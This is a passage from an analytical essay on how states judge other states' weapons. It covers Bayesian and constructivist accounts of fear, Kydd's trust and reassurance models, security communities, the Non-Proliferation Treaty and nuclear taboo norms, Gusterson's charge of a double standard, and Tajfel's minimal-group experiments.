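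This point is fair, because Bayes' rule is a method for revising a probability and doesn't supply the first one. But rationalists can accept it, since an estimate with a social origin can still be a reasonable summary of how a country has behaved. The reply is a rival explanation only if shared beliefs don't match the evidence, or if interaction has changed what the two countries want.

Wendt's own history also gives Copeland some support. Wendt says the modern state system has fallen back into a world of enemies when a powerful state had an internal revolution and rejected the existing rules. His clearest examples are revolutionary France and Hitler's Germany. Copeland thinks leaders must prepare for just this kind of change.

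A theory can combine inference about intentions with changing interests. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) presents a formal model in which how one state treats another can change what the other wants. A benign state then has an extra reason to start cooperating, and sometimes to continue after an uncooperative response, because cooperation might make the other state friendlier. Two benign states can still end up in conflict in this model. A formal model can't establish whether, or how often, real states change in this way.

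### Three tests

*Rationalism v. Constructivism*, a 2002 chapter by James Fearon and Alexander Wendt, concluded that the dispute between their two approaches is about how to study international relations rather than about international relations themselves, according to a blog summary by Taylor (2010). That seems right for many cases, because the two accounts predict the same thing whenever a state's identity and conduct go together, as Britain's do. If an enemy makes peace and stops threatening its neighbours in the same year, both predict that fear will fall. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need cases in which the relationship and the evidence about intentions predict different levels of fear.

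One test is to tell people what a state has done and what it intends, varying only its name. If the name is just a clue to intentions, the gap in perceived threat should shrink, though it may not close completely even among perfect Bayesians, because they may doubt what the researcher tells them. Suppose people are told that the state is benign, and they assume such reports are right 90 percent of the time. The probability of hostility they assign then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for a state they suspected, and from 0.01 to about 0.001 for one they trusted. Most of the gap disappears, but the suspected state still seems far more dangerous. People may also be thinking about accidents or the next government, which a statement of present intentions doesn't cover. If a gap remained after the researcher had also addressed these concerns, it would be hard for a rationalist to explain.

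If the gap did close, the only answer left to constructivists would be that reading about a state's peaceful conduct led people to think of it as a friend, and that they feared it less for that reason. A researcher could check this by asking people how they see the state as well as how much they fear it.

Researchers can also test whether observers' fear depends on traits that have no bearing on intentions. Suppose two states have the same record, the same kind of government and the same disputes, but the people of one look more like the observers' own compatriots. If observers fear the other state more, they are not drawing a sound inference. But few traits are completely uninformative. A shared language, for example, may go with shared institutions or a history of cooperation. And observers who wrongly believe that a trait predicts aggression are still inferring intentions, but from a false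 premise. Even a clear result would not show that Wendt is right, because friendship in his sense requires knowledge that both sides share, and a prejudice can exist on one side alone.

The remaining test is whether fear persists after contrary evidence. If an observer puts the probability that a state is hostile at 0.8, and the state then does something that a benign state is four times as likely to do as a hostile one, the probability should fall to 0.5. After a second such act it should fall to 0.2, and after a third to about 0.06. One psychological explanation for an estimate that hardly changes is that the observer interprets each act to fit a fixed image of the enemy. Wendt suggests a different mechanism, in which some groups inside a state come to need the enemy. Those who profit from an arms race lobby for more spending, and they gain most when the other side looks like a threat to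 the nation's existence. If they succeed, they help make enmity part of the state's identity. Rationalists could accept the claim about lobbying, which describes people pursuing their own interests, but would resist the claim about identity.

Persistent fear can be reasonable, though. If a hostile state would have made the same friendly gesture, an observer has no reason to change her mind. The test therefore has to use acts that a hostile state would be unlikely to imitate, such as giving up the weapons it would need for an attack. Even then, as Yoder points out, it is often hard to tell which issue motivates a state's actions. A government that gives up its claim to a border province may have become more peaceful, or it may never have cared much about the province.

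## Trust between states and what produces it

Most scholars of trust agree that one state trusts another when it expects the other not to exploit its cooperation, but they disagree about where that expectation comes from. Andrew Kydd, a rationalist political scientist, treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants, which a state forms from evidence and revises when the evidence changes. Many constructivists think that trust comes from shared identity and long habit, and that when trust is strong enough, neither side considers war with the other.

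### Kydd's model of trust

Kydd gives his fullest account in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He assumes that there are two types of state. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy.

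Suppose two states have signed an arms agreement, and each must choose whether to cooperate by keeping to it or defect by secretly building more weapons. A trustworthy state's payoffs might be:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **It defects** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other state cooperates, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Cooperating is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. For an untrustworthy state the 4 and the 3 change places, so it does better by defecting whatever the other does.

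Two trustworthy states can fall short of this threshold even if each has a fairly good opinion of the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is trustworthy, and a 0.8 chance that B, if trustworthy, would trust A enough to cooperate. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just under 2/3, and A defects. If B reasons the same way, each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

The threshold also depends on how much harm the other side could do. If B acquires a weapon that lowers A's payoff for being exploited from 0 to −4, A should cooperate only if p is at least 6/7. If the payoff falls to −100, p must be about 0.99. In either case, a state that was 80 percent sure of its partner's cooperation should stop cooperating, even though its opinion of its partner has not changed. So in Kydd's model, a state needs more trust to cooperate with a partner that has a more destructive weapon. This assumes that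 the weapon changes nothing else. A weapon that also deterred a common enemy could make cooperation more valuable and so lower the threshold.

### How costly gestures build trust

States that start below the threshold can try to reassure each other. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that this can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A sufficiently risky gesture then builds trust because an untrustworthy state would not have made it.

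In his model the two states play twice, and the first round can have lower stakes. Suppose each state gives the other a 1/3 chance of being trustworthy, and the first-round payoffs are a fraction s of those in the table. Suppose also that only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, and that they cooperate in the second only if both states cooperated in the first.

An untrustworthy state might pretend to be trustworthy by cooperating in the first round. It would then get 3s rather than 4s from a trustworthy partner and 0 rather than 2s from an untrustworthy one, an average loss of 5s/3. But it would have a 1/3 chance of exploiting its partner in the second round and getting 4 rather than 2, an average gain of 2/3. So pretending leaves it worse off on average if s is above 0.4. A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round loses 2s if its partner is untrustworthy, but gains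 s at once and 2 more in the second round if its partner is trustworthy. Its average gain is 2/3 − s, so cooperating is worthwhile if s is below 2/3.

A gesture involving between 40 and 67 percent of the full stakes shows whether a state is trustworthy. Untrustworthy states would imitate smaller gestures, and trustworthy states wouldn't dare to make larger ones.

Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other, as long as they start small enough. But with these payoffs, the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls. If initial trust is 0.1, the first-round stakes must be between about 10.5 and 11.8 percent of the full stakes. No government can measure the stakes of an arms agreement that finely, so the result is less encouraging for bitter enemies than Kydd's conclusion suggests.

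Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. The experimenters assigned each player a benign or hostile type and told them how likely their partner was to be benign. After the first round, players could earn 50 cents by guessing their partner's type. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicts. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes but nearly 85 percent at the highest, so players were right to find cooperation more reassuring when the stakes were higher.

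However, when the initial chance of a benign partner was 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes, including some at which the model predicts they would always succeed. The participants were students playing for a dollar, not governments, but Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment as an easy test of the model. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) suggest in *The Price of Peace* that reassurance might fall short partly because people tend to accept signals that fit what they already believe and dismiss those that don't. This would make reassurance hardest where trust is lowest.

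A state can avoid some of the risk by making its gesture at home, where what it stands to lose depends less on what the other side does. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. His government then began economic reforms and cracked down on communists, which a communist agent would have been unlikely to do. By October the American ambassador was sending hopeful reports to Washington. The crackdown harmed its victims, but Washington cared mainly about which side Park was on.

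### Security communities

Karl Deutsch, another political scientist, worked with an interdisciplinary group at Princeton in 1953–54. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024), he combined the group's findings with his own ideas about how political units integrate. He and seven co-authors presented the result in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They examined historical cases in which countries had united, stayed united or broken up, and asked whether the North Atlantic area could become a security community, whose members expect to settle their disputes without war.

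In an amalgamated security community, formerly separate units have merged under one government, as the American states have. In a pluralistic one, the members keep their own governments, as the United States and Canada do. A common government does not guarantee peace, since the United States had one when its Civil War began in 1861. Norway and Sweden shared a king until 1905 and have since lived peacefully as separate countries. According to an essay in E-International Relations, Deutsch's group found pluralistic communities somewhat easier to create and preserve. They thought such a community needs compatible political values, governments that respond to one another's needs, and enough familiarity for each to predict what the others will do.

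Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett gave the idea a constructivist form in *Security Communities* (1998), which describes three phases. A common threat or an economic opportunity may first bring states together. In the nascent phase, they often set up organisations that can check whether everyone is keeping their promises. In the ascendant phase, their armed forces cooperate more closely and they begin to fear each other less. By the mature phase, they identify with each other and trust each other without monitoring.

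Because deterrence can also produce a long peace, Adler and Barnett look for other signs of a security community, such as unfortified borders between members, a shared view of who the enemies are, and military planners who don't count fellow members among them. This last sign bears most directly on weapons, but it can mislead. Officers draw up some war plans for practice. In 1930 the American government approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada, though hardly anyone expected such a war. A state may also make no plans against a neighbour because the neighbour is too weak to worry about.

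Kydd's kind of trust and Deutsch's kind of community can work together. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, treats the conditions for joining NATO as costly signals. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to meet standards on issues such as democracy and disputes with their neighbours before joining, which less cooperative states would have been unwilling to do. But Kydd also argues that enlargement damaged trust between NATO and Russia. Meeting the standards reassured the alliance but not Moscow, so the same Polish forces could seem safer to Germany and more threatening to Russia.

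### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks that trust between enemies often begins with individual leaders. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond and then set aside the possibility of betrayal instead of calculating its probability. In Kydd's model, trust follows a convincing gesture. Wheeler thinks trust can come first, because leaders may not read a gesture correctly until they trust the person who made it.

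One of his cases is India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. They signed a declaration that included promises to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But Pakistan's army was already preparing to seize positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil, and by May the two countries were fighting there.

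People still dispute how much Sharif knew about the operation. If he knew, Vajpayee had misjudged him. If he didn't, Vajpayee may have judged him correctly, but Sharif could not guarantee what his army would do, and its chief overthrew him that October. Either way, trust in Sharif was a poor guide to what Pakistan would do. Trust in a leader can make a country's weapons safer only to the extent that the leader controls them, and only while he stays in office.

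Ku and Mitzen (2022) argue in *The Dark Matter of World Politics* that scholars interested in leaders have neglected another type of trust, a feeling of confidence in the international system itself. If this trust exists, it could help explain why relations between states don't have to start from nothing whenever a leader leaves.

### Does a partner's new weapon go unnoticed?

The two accounts differ on how officials respond when a trusted partner acquires a new weapon. On Kydd's account, they work out how much harm it could do to their country and conclude that the chance of the partner using it against them is low enough to accept. On the identity account, they may discuss its cost or how it would help against a common enemy, but nobody asks whether the partner could use it against their own country.

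Deutsch's idea of a security community is compatible with either answer. The catalogue description of the 1957 book refers to communities in which war "becomes highly improbable", and Kydd's model requires a belief of this kind. But Five Books' recommendation of the book, *Political Community in the North Atlantic Area*, describes communities in which war "has become unthinkable".

A state might also have good reasons to stop asking the question. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) presents a model in which a player checks a partner's actions until it has seen enough cooperation, then stops checking. When checking takes substantial resources, such strategies can outcompete others. For example, if a check costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $50 from a partner that had turned hostile, it is worth making only if the chance of hostility is above 1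 in 50. If the loss would be $1 million, the check is worth making at any chance above one in a million. The shortcut therefore suits a fishing agreement better than a nuclear arsenal. A government that never considers an ally's nuclear weapons a threat must either think the danger is almost zero or not be estimating it at all.

Allies do sometimes object to each other's weapons. In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, called small, independent nuclear forces "dangerous". He worried that an ally acting alone might start or widen a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, not that France would attack the United States. He soon explained that he had not meant Britain, whose bombers coordinated their targets with the American force. American officials thus treated two friends' arsenals differently depending on who would control their use, which shows that friendship doesn't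 stop officials from thinking about a weapon's risks. But this is also what one would expect if they never considered the possibility of a French attack on the United States.

Unthinking trust may be unusual even between friendly states. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied how European microstates have dealt with their partners over several centuries and found that most of them hedge, for instance by insisting on opt-out clauses. This is better evidence about treaties than about fear of invasion, since a small state can want a way out of an agreement without expecting its partner to send troops.

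Officials' private documents would be better evidence. Regular assessments of whether an ally might attack would favour Kydd, although a lack of them could mean either that nobody had thought of the question or that somebody had settled it long ago. Another test is how officials react when an ally makes a threat. If they are updating a probability, each hostile act should reduce their trust somewhat. If they are relying on habit, early incidents might change very little until one makes them consider the danger, after which trust could fall quickly. The habit account seems to better describe how close allies think in quiet times, while Kydd's more easily explains how they could have learned to trust each other and why they might stop.

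### Was it trust that kept the peace?

A realist could object that trust did little to keep the peace in the North Atlantic. The Soviet threat gave Western European governments a strong reason to stay together, and American protection reduced their need to arm against one another. France's acceptance of West German rearmament in the 1950s fits this explanation well. It required little trust, because West Germany joined an alliance under American leadership, promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and had allied troops stationed there.

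When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the members of NATO did not start preparing for war with each other. This suggests that something besides the Soviet threat had helped keep them at peace. That could be American power, since American troops stayed in Europe.

Greece and Turkey are a better comparison. Both joined NATO in 1952 and, like the other members, had American protection, yet they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over an uninhabited islet in 1996, and each has long planned for a conflict with the other. Alliance membership evidently doesn't remove fear of another member's weapons. But American pressure may well have stopped these crises from becoming wars, so the comparison supports the realist explanation of peace but counts against a realist explanation of trust.

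American power also can't explain why Canadians have usually felt safe from the United States, since that power would be the source of any danger. It doesn't easily explain the peace between Norway and Sweden either, which began well before the United States had troops in Europe. Wendt cited both pairs of countries as evidence against Mearsheimer, but a realist can still reply that conquest would not have been worthwhile.

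Trust may also have been necessary for American power to have its effect. Kydd (2005) argues that a dominant state can bring about cooperation only if others trust it enough, and that the United States took steps to reassure Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, argues more generally that some people have an ideological belief that others are trustworthy, and that this belief comes before security institutions and helps states build them. If so, trust can't be merely a by-product of the alliance. But this general belief wouldn't explain why a government trusts one state more than another.

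The objection also confuses trust that an ally won't attack with trust that it will come to one's defence. *Trans-atlantic (mis)trust in perspective* (Pesu and Sinkkonen, 2023) links trust within NATO to inequality among its members and their fear of abandonment, which mainly concerns defence. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* likewise reports that political polarisation in the United States lowers foreign trust in it, whichever party governs. A European who doubts that the Americans would defend her country has a reason to want more weapons at home, but that doubt alone doesn't give her a reason to fear American weapons.

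## Norms about who may hold a weapon

A government can object to another state's weapon because it thinks states of that kind shouldn't have one, even if it doesn't distrust that state in particular. It is then appealing to a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind. A treaty sets out much of the standard for nuclear weapons.

### The treaty's two classes of state

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

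Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help making them. Article III requires them to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear activities. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over their weapons or help others build them. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though only states with nuclear weapons can disarm. These duties are uneven because inspectors can look for breaches of Article II, while Article VI sets no deadline, so a government could negotiate for decades without giving up a warhead.

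The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a device before 1967. Conduct is not a criterion, as it can be when some AI companies vet users for access. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can't qualify however carefully it guards its weapons. The treaty also has no provision for stripping one of the five of its status for bad behavior. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which any of the five could block under Article VIII.

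Veljković's *Orientalism as a Factor in the Development of International Law* traces the divide between nuclear powers and Third World states directly to these provisions. But the treaty put China among the five nuclear powers and left out West Germany, Sweden and Japan, so it didn't simply divide the West from everyone else. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained. According to the IAEA, the agency that carries out the inspections, those abstaining included India and Brazil, but also France, Spain and Portugal.

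It is unclear whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the five recognized nuclear arsenals legitimate or only permits them temporarily. The preamble lists eliminating all existing stockpiles as a goal, which suggests the permission is temporary. In 1995, however, the members extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament. Indian critics have called the result "nuclear apartheid".

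### A norm against use

A norm about who may possess a weapon is different from a norm about using it. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) describes a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. This prohibition applies to every state that has them, including the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. A state can break one norm while keeping the other, as North Korea has done by building and testing nuclear weapons without using them in war.

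Tannenwald defines the taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, not as the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. She therefore looks at what American officials said when they could have used the weapons without fear of nuclear retaliation. In 1945 the few who had doubts about using the bomb had to justify them. During the Korean War, officials worried about opinion abroad, including reports from Third World officials that the United States was "willing to use mass destruction methods on Asians but not on Europeans." By the 1991 Gulf War, top officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons, and the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly explained that "we just don't do things like that." American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons at the time.

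Although the taboo on using nuclear weapons applies to everyone, observers still have to judge who takes it seriously. Tannenwald suggests that some states uphold it from conviction and others only because they fear the consequences of breaking it. She also finds that it became part of what people meant by a "civilized" state, as in the Gulf War remark, aimed at Saddam Hussein, that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons. The taboo therefore gave observers a new way to tell holders apart. Someone who believes that one government finds nuclear use unthinkable and another only fears the consequences can reasonably be less afraid of the first.

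That belief may be wrong. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and it made veiled nuclear threats against Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald notes that it has also steadily resisted any legal ban on first use. Since acquiring nuclear weapons, China has promised not to use them first. Such promises are easy to make, but anyone who sorts holders by their declared aims should take them into account.

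Tannenwald's evidence is mostly American, and she admits that an open democracy may be an easy case for showing that norms matter. In a 2005 article, she sets out the rival view that a tradition of non-use would reflect the interests of the most powerful nuclear states. Her earlier article contains a good answer, which is that American governments long resisted the taboo and that small states without nuclear weapons benefit from it most. The rival view is more plausible for the norm against possession, which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons while others had to forgo them.

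### Responsible powers and rogue states

The terms "responsible nuclear powers" and "rogue states" don't appear in the treaty. People who call a holder responsible usually mean that it guards its weapons well, doesn't spread the technology, and keeps its arsenal for deterrence. In the 1990s American officials used "rogue state" for countries such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which they accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction and supporting terrorism.

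Both labels combine a description of what a state has done with a judgment about what it should be allowed to have. A listener who trusts the speaker may accept the judgment without checking the description. The labels also depend on the speaker's policy. In June 2000 the US State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern", and the next administration soon revived the old term, though the countries had changed little.

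Libya shows how a state can shed the label. *Third World Wars and Third-World Wars* quotes the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi as wanting Libyans to be like the Chinese, "poor and riding donkeys, but respected and possessing an atom bomb." In December 2003 he gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme, and he gained some acceptance by doing so. The United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. India, by contrast, won American acceptance while keeping its nuclear weapons.

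A state can also be labelled responsible and potentially irresponsible at the same time. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises a 2014 article by R. Das on how Americans and Indians talk about nuclear relations. Das found that this talk presents India both as a rational, responsible partner and as a potentially irresponsible non-Western country that needs watching.

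Breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains who gets called a rogue. Van Wyk, Kinghorn and colleagues (2007), in *The International Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, point out that Israel has nuclear weapons and never signed, while Iraq was a member and ran a secret weapons programme anyway. American officials called Iraq a rogue but not Israel. They could have argued that Israel broke no promise, but India and Pakistan hadn't signed either, and the United States imposed sanctions on both after their 1998 tests. Israel has never openly tested, so the cases aren't quite parallel, but its friendship with the United States very likely made a difference.

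### Securitisation

Calling a state a rogue doesn't by itself license sanctions or war. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a theory of the further steps in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitisation, and it works as follows:

1. A speaker, often a political leader, presents something as a threat.
2. The speaker claims that the threat is existential, meaning that it endangers the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation.
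3. The audience accepts the claim.
4. Its acceptance legitimises exceptional measures, which would otherwise break the normal rules of politics.

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* calls the speaker's claim a "speech act", meaning that saying the words does something, as when someone makes a promise or names a ship. Until the audience accepts the claim, it is only what Léonard and Kaunert call a "securitizing move". The definition in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) also makes acceptance by a relevant audience a condition for emergency measures.

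In January 2002 President George W. Bush placed Iraq in an "axis of evil" with Iran and North Korea. That October he warned that final proof of Iraq's nuclear programme might come as a mushroom cloud. Congress accepted his case and authorised war the same month, but the United States could not persuade the UN Security Council to approve an invasion. After the invasion in March 2003, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

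Van Wyk and colleagues conclude that the United States "created" the threat of nuclear weapons in Iraq. This goes too far, because Iraq had run a secret programme before 1991, and that record made the later claim easier to believe. But Bush did persuade Congress to act against a capability that Iraq no longer had.

Stritzel (2007) cites a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which securitisation constructs an "intersubjective understanding" that something is an existential threat. This brings the theory close to Wendt's, but the theory doesn't explain why an audience accepts such a claim about one holder and rejects it about another. If Bush had said the same about Britain, Congress would have dismissed the claim, even though Britain's arsenal was real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde say that success depends partly on the speaker's authority and on features of the alleged threat. For weapons,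 those features would have to include the holder's past conduct and relationship with the audience.

War Prevention Initiative's *Indian U.S. Nuclear Weapon Discourse Share Beliefs of Superiority* quotes research reporting that Indian leaders saw Pakistan's nuclear programme as an existential threat because Pakistan had long wanted to revise the status quo in South Asia. They saw China's earlier programme as part of the great powers' Cold War rivalry. A speaker in Delhi would have found it easier to present the Pakistani programme as a threat that justified exceptional measures.

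### Gusterson's charge of a double standard

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, thinks the West's judgments about who may hold such weapons reflect prejudice. He published an early version of the argument in *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (Gusterson 1991) and a later one in a 1999 article. He draws on Edward Said's idea of Orientalism, a way of speaking in which "we" are rational and disciplined while "they" are impulsive and ruled by ancient passions.

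Gusterson (2006) says in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* that Americans of all political views think they can live with the arsenals of the five established nuclear powers but not with those of Third World countries. Kenneth Adelman, an official under Ronald Reagan, feared that "some miserable Third World country" would use the weapons out of desperation or incivility. Hans Bethe, a physicist who spent decades working for disarmament, thought that "more responsible countries" needed nuclear weapons to deter such use. Gusterson examines four reasons people give for the distinction and argues that each also counts against the established powers.

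One objection to India having nuclear weapons is that it is poor. After India's 1974 test, an official in Washington said he didn't see how it would grow more rice. Gusterson replies that the United States had millions of poor and homeless people of its own and was spending 4 percent of its national product on its military, compared with India's 2.8 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since a poor country gives up more when it diverts the same share of its income. Still, while India's poverty might make its bomb a bad purchase, it isn't evidence that India is likely to use it.

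Deterrence between India and Pakistan may be unstable because their missiles would arrive within minutes, so each might fire in haste for fear of losing its weapons. Commentators contrasted this with the Cold War, when missiles supposedly took more than half an hour. Gusterson points out that this was true only of land-based intercontinental missiles. Submarines could fire from close to the other side's coast, and the United States had once based Jupiter missiles near the Soviet Union.

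He adds that the superpowers made matters worse by putting several accurate warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 100 missiles and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one of them. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired all its missiles would destroy only 50. With ten, it could destroy all 100 by firing 20 and have 80 left. Each side then has more reason to shoot first. India and Pakistan had no such missiles in the 1990s, so Gusterson was right that superpower deterrence had been less stable in this respect. This difference may not last, since India tested a missile with multiple warheads in 2024.

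A new holder of nuclear weapons may lack the locks, sensors and training that prevent accidents. Gusterson responds by pointing to America's own safety record. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and in 1979 a training tape made warning computers report a Soviet attack. However, the United States improved its safeguards after such accidents, and a new holder may not have had time to do the same. But a small arsenal with warheads stored apart from missiles may be less prone to accidents than a large one on alert.

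**Immature leaders.** In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson cites descriptions of foreign leaders as children, such as a *New York Times* suggestion that North Korea was jealous of the attention Iran was getting. He replies that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and that Richard Nixon boasted of it. He adds that his students took his argument more seriously once Donald Trump was president. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a new leader can change how people see their own country's arsenal, even though the weapons are the same.

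Gusterson is less convincing on public opinion. Bill Potter, an arms control analyst, had written that voters might restrain nuclear decisions in countries such as Sweden and Japan, but less so in many developing ones. Gusterson objects that Britain, France and the United States all acquired the bomb without public debate. But all three of his examples are countries that built the bomb, and Sweden decided against it after years of public argument. His examples show that democracy doesn't guarantee restraint, but they don't rule out that voters sometimes make a difference.

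A related fear is that a government will collapse and lose control of its weapons. A Hoover Institution essay warns that coups, revolutions or factional fighting could cause this in new nuclear states. It also mentions Russia's "loose nukes", so the concern evidently extends to established nuclear states. However, predictions of collapse have so far been wrong about North Korea. Inkstick's *Oriental Is for Rugs, Not for Foreign Policy* observes that writers have been forecasting the end of its regime since the early 1990s.

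### Real differences and more holders

Gusterson shows that established holders have the failings people attribute to new ones, but not that they have them to the same degree. If one state had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing control of a weapon and another had a 1 percent chance, both would have the problem, but the second would warrant ten times as much worry.

Some of these differences are real. In the early 2000s investigators uncovered a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, which had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A comparison of how well states control their nuclear secrets should include that network, along with the Soviet spies who stole secrets from the wartime American bomb project. Declared aims can differ too, since a government that threatens to destroy its neighbour gives that neighbour a reason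 for fear unrelated to prejudice. Gusterson could accept all this and still complain that people assume the differences without checking. He seems right about many of the remarks he quotes, though the unchecked assumptions behind them may still be true.

Another argument against new holders applies even if they are no worse than the old ones. Suppose every holder has the same independent 0.1 percent chance each year of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is about 14 percent with five holders and about 24 percent with nine, the number today. The number of pairs that might fight also grows, from 10 with five holders to 36 with nine, and to 300 with 25, the highest number John F. Kennedy feared in 1963. The danger probably grows too, though more slowly than the number of pairs, because most pairs have no quarrel.

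Some deterrence theorists disagree, because they think nuclear weapons make governments more careful about starting wars. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002) argues that the weapons stabilise and destabilise at the same time, so any new arsenal involves a trade-off. If so, it may be reasonable to oppose a tenth nuclear-armed state even if its weapons would prevent some wars.

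If adding a holder increases the risk, removing one reduces it as much, so the argument from numbers also counts against existing arsenals. Gusterson favours abolishing nuclear weapons, and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The argument also can't explain why people fear one existing holder more than another, because it treats all holders alike.

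### Whether norms cause the difference or justify it

Political relations predict Americans' fear of another country's nuclear weapons better than legal status does. The United States plans for nuclear war with Russia and China, which are both among the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. It doesn't treat Israel's weapons as a threat to itself, although Israel is outside the five. If the norm against possession caused people's fears, Americans should fear the weapons of states outside the five more than those of the five, but they don't consistently do so.

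The norm can still change perceptions indirectly, by making the same act stronger evidence of hostility. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as ordinary modern arms. At that time, a nuclear programme was weak evidence of hostility. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one state in five is hostile and that, before the norm, 50 percent of hostile states and 30 percent of benign ones would start a programme. An observer who discovers a programme should then put the chance that its owner is hostile at about 29 percent. If the norm reduces those shares to 30 percent and 3 percent, the chance rises to about 71 percent. The same effect occurs whenever a norm deters benign states more than hostile ones.

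In that case the norm causes part of the fear, and the fear is reasonable. The effect should be strongest for a state that signed the treaty and then built weapons in secret, as Iraq tried to do, and weaker for one that never signed. It should also be weak when observers already know the holder well, which may be why Israel's weapons don't alarm Americans.

Norms probably serve more as a justification when officials apply them differently to different holders. If officials condemn one state for staying outside the treaty but overlook this in a friendly state, the treaty can't be their real reason. Gusterson makes the stronger claim that fear of "rogue states" helped to justify American military programmes after the Soviet Union collapsed. He may be right, but the fear could have been sincere even if it was useful to the military. His claim that race shapes these fears is easier to test, because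 survey experiments can vary the race of a state's people while keeping its weapons the same.

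## The psychology of in-groups and enemies

Gusterson traces the West's fear of new nuclear states to an old way of talking about the East. Social psychologists have found that people favor their own side even without such a history, including when a researcher has just invented the groups. This preference could therefore affect how people judge another country's weapons before that country has done anything.

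### Tajfel's minimal groups

In 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described an experiment with 64 boys, aged 14 and 15, from a school near Bristol. The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen. Tajfel then told each boy which group he belonged to, such as those who had guessed too high, though he had assigned the groups at random. Alone in a cubicle, each boy divided small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any money to himself. When the recipients came from different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own.

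In a second experiment, Tajfel told the boys that their groups reflected a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to choose how many points each group would get. One set of options ran from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other, through 13 each, to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. A boy who wanted the most points for his own group, or for everyone, should have chosen 19 and 25, while one who wanted to be fair should have chosen 13 each. Only a boy who wanted his group to finish ahead had reason to choose 7 and 1, which gave it a lead of 6 but 12 fewer points than it could have had. On average the boys leaned towards 7 and 1, though many moderated their choices out of fairness. Tajfel and Michael Billig later found favouritism even when people knew they had been assigned to groups at random.

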